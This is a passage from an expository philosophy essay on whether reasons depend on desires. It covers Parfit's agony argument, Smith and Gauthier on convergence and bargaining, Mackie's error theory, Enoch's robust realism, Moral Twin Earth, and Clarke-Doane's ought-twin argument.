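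This is a coherent way to resist Williams, but it makes mistakes hard to identify. Owen's family could also say that he needs a conversion, after which he would see the importance of military honour. We want to reply that they are offering to indoctrinate him, whereas the man with the wallet needs help to see things correctly. According to Cadilha, McDowell thinks we can draw that distinction only from within an ethical outlook we already have, by using some parts of it to criticise others. He thinks the search for an outside standard is a fantasy. Cadilha worries that people will then simply reproduce the outlook they grew up with.

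McDowell also gives up the charge of irrationality, which Williams thought was bluff. If the man with the wallet can't reason his way to returning it, he needn't be irrational for keeping it. So McDowell's external reasons, like the realist's, give us no reason to expect that good reasoning would lead strange agents to our values.

### Future agony

Derek Parfit thought that desire-based theories leave out something more basic than morality. In *Normativity*, he criticized R. M. Hare's response to a young Swiss guest who had read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded the guest that to say something matters is only to express someone's concern, and that since the guest was concerned about several things, he couldn't mean that nothing mattered. Parfit replied that "matters" has another sense, which Hare didn't understand, in which suffering matters and our concern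 isn't what makes it matter.

Parfit's agony argument tries to show this with a case in which the only suffering is the agent's own. Shemmer (2020) discusses it at length in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. Suppose you know that you will be in agony next year unless you do something now. You surely have a reason to do it. But a desire-based theory, as Parfit understands it, derives all your present reasons from your present desires. If you have no desire now to avoid the agony, even after thinking it over carefully, and nothing else you want now depends on avoiding it, the theory implies that you have no reason to act. Parfit concludes that the theory is false. His argument works with an agent who is reckless about his whole future, which is less odd than being indifferent to future Tuesdays.

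Street accepts the implication that Parfit finds absurd. On her view, if the person doesn't care about the agony now, and nothing else he values would lead him to care, he has no reason now to prevent it, though he will have plenty of reason to end it when it comes. David Sobel, another defender of desire-based theories, finds this too implausible to accept. He holds that agony by definition includes disliking what you feel, and that disliking is a kind of desire, so you will have a reason to avoid the agony when it comes. He then adds a principle of rationality, the *reason transfer principle*, on which you have a reason now to help bring about whatever you will later have a reason to get. On his view, all your reasons still come from your desires, including future ones.

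Shemmer accepts that only present desires are basic sources of reasons, and he doubts that Sobel is entitled to his principle. Sobel says that following it serves one's concerns, but this assumes that a person's future concerns should count now, which is the point in dispute. Sobel also says that you and your future self are the same person. Shemmer answers that your birthday ten years from now is yours too, and you have no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also has odd results. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and care only about accumulating money. You see nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't appeal to you now. It seems doubtful that you must start saving for the person you will become.

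His own proposal lies between the two. People often misjudge what they care about, so they can have good reason to adopt stable policies towards the future instead of following whatever they seem to care about now. A careless young hiker who jumps between rocks along a cliff may care more about his later life than he supposes. Such people will often have a reason now to take future pain into account. But whether they do depends on the person, so the proposal doesn't give Parfit the universal reason he wanted.

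Sobel's principle would give him a reason to avoid his future agony, which counts in its favour if we are very sure that everyone has such a reason. But it wouldn't give Caligula a reason to spare his victims, because it transfers reasons from a person's later self to his earlier self, and Caligula will never feel his victims' agony.

### Whether informed agents would want the same things

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith ties reasons to what an agent would desire if fully rational. This resembles Williams's view, but Smith thinks that all fully rational agents would desire the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is optimistic that agents with full information who resolved the conflicts among their desires would converge, whatever desires they started with. Reasons would then depend on idealised desires, but not on whose desires they were.

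On Smith's view, fully rational agents can converge on what is to be done in each set of circumstances even if their tastes differ, because a person's tastes count as part of her circumstances. They could all want a wine-lover to have wine and a beer-lover to have beer. Their method would resemble the search for reflective equilibrium, applied to desires instead of judgments. As evidence for convergence, Smith cites the agreement that moral argument has often produced among people who at first disagreed sharply.

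David Sobel objected in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that nothing guarantees this convergence. Information and coherence change the desires people already have, and it isn't clear why those starting points should stop mattering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar objection from Joyce, that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they started with.

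Caligula shows how this could happen. If he learned every fact about his victims, including exactly how their pain feels, he might simply become better at hurting them. His desires are also already systematic, since a single general desire explains all the rest. Smith could say that a fully rational agent wouldn't want others to suffer, but then he needs an account of rationality that excludes that desire, which he later sought in the nature of agency. The historical evidence doesn't help much either, because the people who came to agree were all human and probably shared a good deal to begin with.

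Smith holds that when we say someone has a reason, we imply that all fully rational agents would want the same thing in that person's circumstances. His theory faces a serious problem if they would want different things, because there would then be no reasons of the kind we thought we had. Williams avoids that result by letting reasons vary between agents.

### Bargains between agents with different ends

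Williams ends his paper with questions about egoists and free riders. He doubts that we can generally show a purely egoistic person to be irrational for not pursuing other people's good, though he allows that we may be able to in special cases. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tries to show that self-interested agents, or agents with any aims, often have reason to accept limits on how they pursue those aims.

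Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever best serves his aims in each encounter. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Suppose that two agents who cooperate get 2/3 each and two who defect get 1/3 each, but if only one defects, he gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single encounter, defecting yields more whatever the other agent does. But constrained maximisers can get 2/3 each if they recognise each other.

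Suppose also that half the population is of each kind and that people meet at random. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and lets him exploit the mistake. In every other meeting, both people defect and get 1/3.

- When a constrained maximiser meets his own kind, he expects 1/3 + *p*/3. When he meets the other kind, he expects 1/3 − *q*/3. His average is 1/3 + (*p* − *q*)/6.
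- When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, he expects 1/3 + 2*q*/3. When he meets his own kind, he gets 1/3. His average is 1/3 + *q*/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if (*p* − *q*)/6 is greater than *q*/3, that is, if *p* is greater than 3*q*. Constrained maximisers therefore have to recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers exploit them. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does better, averaging about 0.43 against the constrained maximiser's 0.42.

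The requirement is stricter when constrained maximisers are rare. If they make up a fraction *r* of the population, *p*/*q* must exceed (1 + *r*)/*r*. The ratio must be above 11 if one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and above 2 even if nearly everyone is.

This calculation doesn't require the agents to like each other or share any final goal. Someone who cares only about counting blades of grass could keep a bargain with someone who cares only about music. This appeals to defenders of a desire-based view, because each agent's reason to keep the bargain comes from what he already wants. But the reason lasts only while the bargain serves those desires. It also depends on people being fairly good at telling who is trustworthy, and a straightforward maximiser who could fake the signs would do better than someone who keeps his bargains.

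Parfit also objected that acting on a disposition may be irrational even if a person benefits from acquiring it. Suppose a constrained maximiser's partner has already done his part and can't retaliate. The maximiser has already gained from being trustworthy, and cheating his partner would now serve the maximiser's aims better. Gauthier replies that if a disposition is rational to have, the choices that express it are rational too. The view that reasons come from an agent's aims doesn't obviously require either answer.

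The calculation also assumes that both parties are better off with an agreement than without one. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain us and that they could have no property. He thought we stand in this relation to animals. He also observed that Europeans had been tempted by their superior power to think they stood in the same relation to the peoples they conquered, and had abandoned both justice and humanity toward them.

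On Gauthier's numbers, a bargain can't protect such creatures, because if we can take whatever we want from them, we already get close to 1 without an agreement. Accepting 2/3 would be a loss, however good we were at recognising honest partners. Gauthier accepted that a morality founded on mutual advantage leaves out animals and others who can't contribute to it. Hume relied on humane feeling to protect the weak, and people who have that feeling have an internal reason to spare them. On Williams's account, an agent has no such reason if he lacks the feeling and couldn't reach it by deliberating from anything else he cares about.

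## Values as facts independent of anyone's attitudes

Non-naturalist realists think that even an agent with no humane feeling has a reason to spare weaker creatures, namely that they would otherwise suffer. They think this fact counts in favour of sparing the creatures even if nobody cares about it, and that no science could establish that it does. The best-known recent defenders of this view are Parfit, Scanlon, Thomas Nagel, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch.

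Scanlon's *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) gives the example of a driver heading fast towards a pedestrian. The fact that the car will hit the pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel is a reason to turn it. Scanlon thinks this is obviously true and that no statement that leaves out the idea of a reason means the same thing.

Someone might suggest instead that the driver has this reason because turning the wheel would satisfy one of his desires. If this is a claim about what "reason" means, Scanlon replies that it describes what would move the driver but leaves out that he *should* turn the wheel. If it is a claim about which things are reasons, it already uses the idea of a reason. Scanlon also thinks it is false, since wanting something worthless doesn't give anyone a reason to get it. A Humean will object that this assumes things can be worthless regardless of what anyone values.

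R. M. Hare doubted that realists were saying anything distinctive. As Parfit reports, Hare thought that what one person calls a "moral intuition" that an act is wrong, and another calls an "attitude of disapproval", is the same experience. He challenged anyone to point to a difference between values being objective and not being objective. Parfit answers that realists are talking about what we believe when we think an act wrong, not the experience of believing it. J. L. Mackie also thought Hare had missed a real difference, though he himself thought there were no objective values. Mackie wrote that if such values existed, people could come to care about something simply by finding out how things are.

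### Relaxed and robust realism

Realists disagree about how much their view must add to what exists. Scanlon's version, often called relaxed or quietist realism, adds very little. He thinks each domain of thought has its own standards for settling what is true and what exists. Arithmetic settles whether there is a prime number between 24 and 28, physics settles whether bosons exist, and thinking about reasons settles whether a driver has a reason to turn the wheel. On his view, once we have done the arithmetic, there is no further question about whether numbers really exist. Scanlon says that people who worry about how we could make contact with reasons outside space and time have let a "spatial metaphor" get "out of hand".

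Nagel wrote in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that values are real in the sense that claims about what people have reason to do can be true or false independently of our beliefs and inclinations. He didn't mean that values are occult entities. Parfit similarly thought that truths about reasons were as true as any truth could be, but had no weighty implications about what exists.

Scanlon doesn't accept every domain that people might invent. Claims in one domain mustn't conflict with truths in another, which rules out witches and ghosts, since people who believe in them expect them to affect the natural world. Thinking within a domain must also lead to reasonably stable results. Nagel mentions the nineteenth-century attempts by William James and Henry Sidgwick to study communication with the dead scientifically, which seem to have produced nothing coherent.

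Scanlon investigates reasons and morality by seeking reflective equilibrium. Nagel illustrates this method with the question of whether to frame and execute an innocent man to calm a mob that will otherwise kill many people. Someone who is sure this would be wrong might explain it by a right not to be killed merely as a means, but would then have to check that this right allows self-defence. He might instead decide that such executions corrupt the courts and lead to more deaths later, or that his reluctance is a useful instinct that misleads him here. Street thinks that surviving this kind of scrutiny makes a judgment true, whereas Scanlon thinks it is our best evidence that the judgment is true, though it could still be false.

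Enoch calls his view robust realism. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he argues that facts about value are part of reality in addition to anything the sciences describe. His earlier paper *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* describes them as truths that we discover "rather than create or construct". In an interview for Marshall's *Shameless realism goes robust*, he says there is something almost dishonest in wanting everything realists want without any commitment about what exists. If the facts he believes in turned out not to exist, he would rather accept error theory than a weaker view. Shafer-Landau is closer to Enoch than to Scanlon. In *Moral Realism* (2003), he argues that natural facts make up every moral fact, much as a lump of clay makes up a statue, but that moral properties are not identical with natural ones.

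Relaxed realism seems to need fewer metaphysical assumptions, but it may leave something unexplained. McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, argues that Scanlon still has to explain what makes one set of standards for action the correct one, when people could invent others, including one that counted extra suffering in an act's favour. Enoch can at least begin to answer by saying that one set fits the facts about value and the others don't, but he then has to give some reason to believe in those facts.

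### What deliberation takes for granted

Enoch's main argument for them starts from what we do when we decide how to act. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If we can't rationally opt out of a project, and the project can't do without a certain thing, then we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. We can't rationally opt out of deliberating about what to do.
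3. Deliberation can't do without irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

A woman deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father seems to be looking for the right answer, and she worries about getting it wrong. She doesn't seem to be predicting which of her desires will prove strongest, and she isn't just picking, as people do between identical tins of soup. Enoch thinks that if she became convinced there was no right answer, she would lose much of her reason for deliberating.

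The first premise generalises a familiar argument about science. We believe in electrons because our best explanations mention them, and we can't reasonably give up explaining the world. Enoch asks why we should treat what we need in order to deliberate any differently.

An obvious answer is that needing something to be true is no evidence that it is. In *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, McPherson and Plunkett (2014) imagine Hallie, who has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her, then threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She clearly ought to make herself believe it, but his threat is no evidence that the belief is true, and his singing is evidence that it is false. Perhaps deliberation likewise gives us only a practical reason to believe in normative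 truths.

Enoch replies that the same suspicion threatens science. The best explanation is a good guide to what exists only if good explanations tend to be true, and we can't show that they do without relying on explanations again. He thinks we are entitled to rely on them because we can't give up explaining, and that the same justification covers deliberation. Some critics say that deliberation requires only *belief* in normative truths, not the truths themselves. *Robust realism* (2026), a university handout, gives his reply that science directly requires only belief in electrons, and we still take that belief to be justified.

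Worsnip accepts this account of science but argues that deliberation is different. When people explain things, they regularly infer that something exists because the best explanation mentions it, and that inference is part of explaining. The woman thinking about her father never infers that normative truths exist because deliberation requires them. Only philosophers arguing for realism do that, and nobody has to argue for realism to decide what to do. So even if we are entitled to whatever methods of reasoning we can't do without, this inference isn't one of them. Lutz (2021, *In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability*) replies to the argument's critics in general that they have missed its core, though he acknowledges that philosophers generally consider it weak.

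It's also unclear why the truths the woman needs must be *irreducibly* normative. McPherson and Plunkett doubt that deliberation would lose its point if value facts were natural facts. On Street's view, the woman can also get the answer wrong, since she may misjudge what follows from the rest of her values. Scanlon would object that she can ask whether she should have those values at all. Street would agree, but would say that she has to ask this about some of her values in light of others. Enoch's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the view that there is nothing to get right than to constructivism.

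### Coin tosses and torture

Enoch's other argument concerns how people should treat each other when they disagree. Suppose two friends can afford one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, so they should compromise, perhaps on strawberry. Now suppose, in an example from Sepielli's review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, that they find a stray dog. One wants to look for its owner, and the other sees nothing wrong with torturing it. It would be absurd for the first friend to offer to toss a coin.

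Enoch turns this contrast into an argument:

1. Suppose that moral judgments merely report preferences.
2. Then moral conflicts are conflicts between preferences.
3. People should settle conflicts between preferences impartially, by compromising or tossing a coin.
4. So people should settle moral conflicts impartially too.
5. But in many moral conflicts, one side may stand its ground.
6. So moral judgments don't merely report preferences.

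He grants that no philosopher holds the crude view he starts from. But he thinks any theory that makes moral facts depend on our responses will have the same problem, unless it treats moral responses as special for no independent reason.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, give a different explanation of these cases. They think we may stand our ground when it is important that we get our way, whether the conflict is moral or not. They compare pairs of cases in which the stakes are as similar as possible:

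- Two friends want to spend an afternoon together. In one version, they disagree about whether a film or tennis would be more fun. In the other, they are volunteering, and disagree about whether it is morally better to help struggling film-makers or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. Manne and Sobel think they should compromise in both versions.
- Jack wants to add shrimp to the meals he shares with Jill. In one version, she finds shrimp disgusting, and in the other she thinks eating them is wrong. She may refuse in both, because having a veto over what we eat matters more than eating whatever we like.

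Enoch accepts that the duty to compromise has many exceptions, but he replies that we should keep the stakes and the need to coordinate constant, then see whether any difference remains. His example is two grieving doctors, neither of whom wants to work. A great deal is at stake for each of them, but neither may simply insist on staying at home. Manne and Sobel answer that the patients' needs explain this, and that if the two were hospital clowns, perhaps both could stay at home.

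The pairs of cases seem to favour Manne and Sobel, but "important" may mean important to someone or important in itself. Defenders of attitude-dependent views need to explain why a dog's agony counts for more than a torturer's fun. A Humean who cares about dogs for their own sake can explain this from her own standpoint, and nothing she values requires her to compromise with the torturer. In *On Standing One's Ground*, Sinclair (2014) uses an analogy with political disputes to give expressivists their own account of when to stand firm. But a Humean can't always also say that the torturer has overlooked a reason. Enoch's argument doesn't establish that he has, since people can be right to stand their ground against someone who has made no mistake.

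### Mackie on disagreement

Mackie gave two arguments for error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). The first, from relativity, begins with the fact that moral codes vary widely between societies and periods. Mackie thought scientists disagree because they draw different conclusions from inadequate evidence, whereas moral disagreements seem to reflect different ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round. If so, we can explain their moral beliefs without supposing that anyone has perceived a moral fact.

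A realist can answer that many of these disagreements come from applying the same principles in different circumstances. Two societies that both value the survival of their members may have different rules about sharing food if only one of them regularly faces famine. Mackie replied that people usually condemn things from an immediate reaction rather than by applying a general principle.

Shafer-Landau points out that philosophers disagree about nearly everything, including whether objective values exist. If lasting disagreement between informed people showed that a question had no objective answer, then Mackie's own claim that there are no objective values couldn't be objectively true. This is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from disagreement that there are no facts. But Mackie's argument was more careful, since he claimed only that people's ways of life explain their moral beliefs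 better than perception of moral facts does.

Parfit responded in *On What Matters* (2011) by predicting that, under ideal conditions, nearly all of us would have sufficiently similar normative beliefs. Everyone would have to know the relevant non-normative facts, use the same normative concepts, understand and carefully reflect on the arguments, and be free from distorting influences. Self-interest, for example, distorts what rich people believe about how much they should give to the poor.

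Smith made a similar claim about desires, and his theory of reasons depended on it. Parfit's claim was about beliefs, and he thought truths about reasons could hold even if nobody agreed about them. But he accepted that he would struggle to claim to know those truths if other people, thinking just as well, reached deeply different conclusions, because he couldn't reasonably suppose that he alone could recognise them.

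If by "we" Parfit meant only human beings, his prediction is fairly plausible, at least about matters such as the badness of agony. But people who share a nature and much of their upbringing might come to agree whether or not they were recognising an independent truth.

If Parfit's prediction of agreement covers every possible reasoner, it must cover agents with very unusual values. An agent who wants others to suffer could agree with Parfit about every normative question, believing that suffering is bad but pursuing it anyway. A harder case is an agent who knows all the facts, has thought through every argument, and still believes that other people's pain is a reason to cause it. Parfit could say that something must be distorting this agent's thinking. But if the only sign of distortion is that the agent disagrees with us, no amount of disagreement could count against the prediction. Parfit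 also requires everyone to use the same normative concepts, which excludes any agent who doesn't think in terms of reasons. His claim therefore gives us little idea of what a mind very unlike ours would believe.

### Mackie on queerness

Mackie's second argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning utterly different from anything else in the universe. He used Plato's Form of the Good to illustrate what they would have to be like. Anyone who knew this Form would both know what to pursue and be moved to pursue it, as if goodness had "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. Mackie also asked how such values could be connected to ordinary facts. People say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and he asked what in the world this "because" could stand for. He also thought we would need a special faculty to detect objective values, which raises the question of how anyone could know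 about them even if they existed.

Many realists deny that values have the motivating power Mackie described. Parfit distinguishes between having a reason and being moved by it, and Enoch thinks someone could recognise that an act was wrong and not care. This makes values less strange, but it also means a realist can't expect a torturer to stop once he learns that what he is doing is wrong.

Relaxed realists also reject Mackie's standard of comparison. Values seem out of place in the universe only if everything real has to resemble what physics describes, and numbers would fail that test too. Nagel adds that sceptics think we *should* believe their conclusion because it seems true on reflection, so they rely on the kind of normative judgment they ask us to distrust. That is a strong reply to someone who doubts all normative truths, but Mackie's target was narrower. Someone could accept that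 there are facts about what the evidence supports while denying that any aim is objectively worth having. Nagel himself accepts that people agree more about mathematics than about morality.

Robust realists face more difficulty, because they agree with Mackie that value facts would be a further part of reality. Enoch accepts that these facts are unlike natural facts, but he also finds it inconceivable that only one of two acts could be wrong if they were alike in every non-moral respect. If wrongness is something beyond an act's natural features, we need to know why it can never vary independently of them. According to Sepielli, Enoch tries to explain this by analysing normative concepts and by appealing to substantive normative principles. For example, if a basic principle makes all gratuitous cruelty wrong, then two acts that are equally and gratuitously cruel must both be wrong. Mackie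 would presumably ask what makes the principle true. Enoch would have to answer that nothing more basic does, and the strength of the argument from queerness depends largely on how unsatisfactory we find that answer.

### Consistent and still mistaken

A man might believe that God created the earth six thousand years ago and planted the fossils to test our faith. His beliefs can be consistent, and no new fossil will change his mind, but he is still wrong about the age of the earth. Realists similarly argue that the coherent Caligula's consistency and knowledge don't make torturing people worthwhile.

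The comparison fits some versions of Caligula better than others. If he believes that his victims' pain is no reason to stop, he has a false belief, like the man with the fossils. But he might believe that their pain is a reason to stop, even a decisive one, and go on torturing them. He would then have no false belief about his reasons, and his fault would be failing to respond to what he knows.

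Scanlon would call only the second Caligula irrational. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he reserves the word, in its clearest sense, for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments about what they have reason to do. The first Caligula's attitudes fit his judgments, so he is badly wrong but not irrational. Parfit, like most people, uses the word more freely, for mistakes so gross that we might also call them crazy. He can therefore call the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays irrational without finding a contradiction in the man's preferences.

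Enoch told Marshall that perhaps every fully rational person would respond negatively to wrong acts, depending on what "rational" means, but that this response isn't what makes the acts wrong. A realist can therefore insist that Caligula has a reason to stop while leaving open whether he is irrational.

A realist who calls the first Caligula irrational may be adding that his mistake is extreme, or that he failed to notice a reason that was in front of him. We similarly accuse the man with the fossils of ignoring evidence he has seen. To support the second criticism of Caligula, the realist has to explain how agents detect reasons, and why hearing his victims scream should have been enough. But neither criticism identifies a step at which his reasoning went wrong.

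## Whether value facts would settle what to do

Naturalist realists can explain more simply how people detect value. They think value facts are natural facts, which we learn about in much the way we learn about health. When Caligula hears his victims scream, he gets evidence of how badly their lives are going. If naturalists are right, this is also evidence of how bad his conduct is, and he needs no special faculty to notice it.

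### "Good" and "water"

Richard Boyd set out the best-known version of this view in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He thought goodness consists in a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, health and artistic expression, along with the social arrangements that sustain them. They form a cluster because they tend to support each other. People who cooperate often become friends, for example, and friends find it easier to cooperate. We learn from experience what belongs to the cluster, so moral knowledge can grow as other knowledge does.

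Boyd didn't think the word "good" *means* any of this. He relied on a theory of how words come to refer to things, which Hilary Putnam and others had developed for words like "water". People referred to H2O for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, because the liquid they drank and washed in was H2O and their contact with it shaped what they said about "water". In 1975, Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is another chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants also call this liquid "water" and use the word in nearly the same way we do, but it seems clear that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O.

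Boyd applied a similar theory to "good". As Väyrynen explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Boyd held roughly that a word refers to a kind of thing if, over time, causal processes tend to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. Philosophers then say the kind *causally regulates* the use of the word. People can refer to something while being badly wrong about it, as Newtonians were about mass. Boyd thought self-interest and other biases had misled people about slavery and the divine right of kings, and that their later agreement brought them closer to the truth.

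### Rivers and sonnets

G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that no such theory could be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* illustrates his argument with the suggestion that goodness is whatever most promotes human welfare. We can accept that something most promotes human welfare and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas we can't sensibly ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore concluded that goodness must be something other than promoting welfare, and that the same test would rule out any other natural definition.

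Naturalists answer that people who understood both "water" and "H2O" could once have wondered whether water was H2O, even though it is. Moore's question may show that we have two concepts, but two concepts can refer to the same property.

Parfit thought that normative facts were too different in kind from natural facts for this answer to work. *What Normativity Cannot Be* (Bedke 2020) reports that he compared the naturalist's claim to saying that rivers are sonnets or that heat is a shade of blue. We can know that rivers aren't sonnets without studying them. Parfit accepted that scientists had discovered what heat is, but he thought the ordinary concept of heat leaves a gap for them to fill, since it is roughly the concept of *whatever* property melts ice and makes us feel warm. He thought the concept of a reason has no such gap.

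Bedke accepts that our concepts rule out some identities, such as justice being the number four. But this leaves open whether justice is a natural property that all and only just things have. Parfit has to show that our concepts rule this out, not just that they don't guarantee it. Bedke thinks the most promising way to do so is to claim that understanding a normative concept is enough to know the nature of the property it is about. Anyone who understood the word "wrong" would then know what wrongness is, and could see that it isn't a natural property. He admits that this claim is highly controversial, and naturalists have no obvious reason to accept it.

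### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story in 1991 to test whether "good" really works like "water". Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that people on Earth call an option "good" if it maximises overall happiness, and that this property causally regulates their use of the word.
2. People on Moral Twin Earth also use the word "good" to decide what to do and to judge each other's conduct. But they apply it to options that they could will as a universal law, and this second property regulates their use of it.
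3. Boyd's theory implies that the two words refer to different properties.
4. Now suppose that an Earthling says it would be good to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a Twin Earthling says it would not be good. On Boyd's theory, both statements could be true, and the speakers would be talking past each other.
5. But they seem to disagree about the same thing.
6. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "good".

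If an Earthling calls a puddle of XYZ "not water" and a Twin Earthling calls it "water", their apparent dispute ends once someone explains the chemistry, and neither needs to persuade the other. But the two people discussing the killing would probably go on arguing even after a linguist told them what regulates their words. Some critics distrust our intuitions about the story, but Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

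Väyrynen thinks the story overlooks Boyd's requirement that people's beliefs tend to become more accurate. If the two communities would eventually converge through unbiased reasoning, then the same property probably regulates both words, and Boyd can accept that the speakers disagree about it. If they would never converge, at least one community lacks any tendency to find out what is good, and Väyrynen thinks it is then unclear whether both are talking about goodness.

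This protects Boyd's theory better when the communities would converge than when they wouldn't. Two communities that would never agree about whom to kill still seem to be in conflict, and calling it a misunderstanding wouldn't resolve it. But naturalists could accept that the words refer to different properties and explain the conflict differently. For example, if one friend says "Let's go to the beach" and the other says "Let's stay at home", they disagree about what to do without contradicting each other.

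Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggests a different amendment in *Good on Twin Earth*. He thinks moral words refer to kinds that matter for moral theory, whether or not those kinds also matter for explaining events. We and the Twin Earthlings could then be trying to refer to the same kind. But each community would have to rely on its own moral views to say which kinds matter.

### Whose word is better

In her 2006 paper, Street uses a similar case to question whether naturalists like this are realists at all. Suppose our attitudes lead us to use "good" for a natural property N, and another community's attitudes lead them to use "good" for a different property, M. A naturalist can say that goodness would still have been N if we had cared about other things, just as water would still have been H2O if we had used the word "water" for something else. Philosophers call this *rigidifying*. Street points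 out that the other community can do the same with M. Each community speaks truly in its own sense of "good", and no standard independent of both their attitudes makes either sense better.

According to Street, a realist has to say that the other community is missing something. A naturalist could say this by claiming that there is a further, independent fact about which natural property goodness is, and that both communities are trying to discover it. But the naturalist would then have to explain how creatures whose values were shaped by evolution could have discovered that fact.

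Boyd had already replied in 1988 that each community would still be inquiring into something independent of its theories and beliefs. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson agrees in *Good as Usual* (2025), where he asks why a lack of disagreement should show that the two groups aren't both expressing mind-independent truths. Comparison with other subjects supports him, since one community might sort stones by weight and another by colour. Their interests would explain why they talk about different facts, but the facts wouldn't depend on those interests.

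Williamson's realism also relies on a general theory about properties. He holds that they are plentiful, so that almost any meaningful description corresponds to one. He also counts two properties as identical if anything that has one must have the other, as with having three sides and having three angles. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he concludes that if torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then *wrongly* torturing children for fun is the same property as torturing children for fun. He thinks the difference between normative and non-normative lies in how we describe things, and he stays neutral between naturalism and non-naturalism.

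This reply works if realism requires only that value statements be true regardless of anyone's attitudes, but it doesn't show that the other community is mistaken. If properties are as plentiful as Williamson thinks, the other community can easily have a property of its own to be right about.

### Ought and ought-twin

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane accepts that realism of Williamson's kind is true, and even "cheap", but argues that it leaves a practical question unanswered and does not give people what they wanted from value facts. Suppose that in some situation we ought to kill one person to save five. Suppose also that people could guide their conduct in the same way by a rival property, *ought-twin*, and that we ought-twin not to kill the one. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know both facts and still have to decide whether to kill.

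A natural reply is that she ought to do what she ought to do. Clarke-Doane grants this, and that she has most reason to kill the one and that doing so would be rational. But she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do, and it would be rational-twin to spare the one. Each kind of fact favours consulting facts of its own kind.

Clarke-Doane calls this the *New Open Question Argument*. Moore argued that knowing all the natural facts leaves open what is good, whereas Clarke-Doane argues that knowing what is good, or what we ought to do, leaves open what to do. Unlike Horgan and Timmons's argument, his doesn't depend on what words refer to. Even if speakers on both planets referred to the same property, an all-knowing linguist could tell the visitor this without settling whether to kill.

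The argument also applies to non-naturalists. Scanlon accepts any domain of thought that is coherent and doesn't conflict with other domains, so he seems committed to truths about ought-twin as well. Enoch raised essentially this problem for Scanlon, but Clarke-Doane thinks that if properties are plentiful, Enoch's robust facts have rivals too.

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane compares the situation to geometry. If two straight lines cross a third, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines must meet on that side in Euclidean geometry but may not in hyperbolic geometry. Someone who believes in both kinds of space needn't ask which geometry is true, only which to use for some purpose. The existence of two geometries doesn't make either depend on our attitudes. But while an engineer can use different geometries for different jobs, the visitor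 can't both kill the one and spare him.

### Four ways to close the question

One of the four realist replies Clarke-Doane considers is that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it, so it's no surprise that knowledge doesn't guarantee action. He answers that he is asking about deliberation, not motivation. This seems right, because someone who decides to get up early and then stays in bed has settled what to do and failed to do it, while the visitor hasn't yet settled what to do, however ready she is to act.

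Realists might also say that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought-twin", meaning that it matches a deeper division in reality. Williamson suggests that the two communities could disagree about this. Clarke-Doane borrows a counterexample from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a more fundamental property because the foods its members like all contain a certain chemical element. This wouldn't show that this community has better taste. Realists might say instead that naturalness is normative. Clarke-Doane replies that ought-twin will then be natural-twin, and the visitor will have to choose again.

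To stop this regress, a realist could deny that rival properties exist. Williamson can't easily do this, because he thinks properties are plentiful. It would also be odd to hold that properties are scarce but include normative ones. Clarke-Doane says that even if there were no rivals, we could still ask whether to consult the normative properties at all. He quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

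Clarke-Doane's answer is weaker when there is only one set of facts about what to do. The visitor's problem was hard because two sets seemed equally binding on her. With only one, she would be saying that she knows she ought, all things considered, to kill the one, but wonders whether to do so. That sounds more like reluctance than an unanswered question. Clarke-Doane points out that someone who sees a drowning child can decide to help without first checking that helping would be good. Bernard Williams would have called that check "one thought too many". But the fact that people can often decide without thinking about what they ought to do doesn't show that they could know what they ought to do and still have the whole decision left to make.

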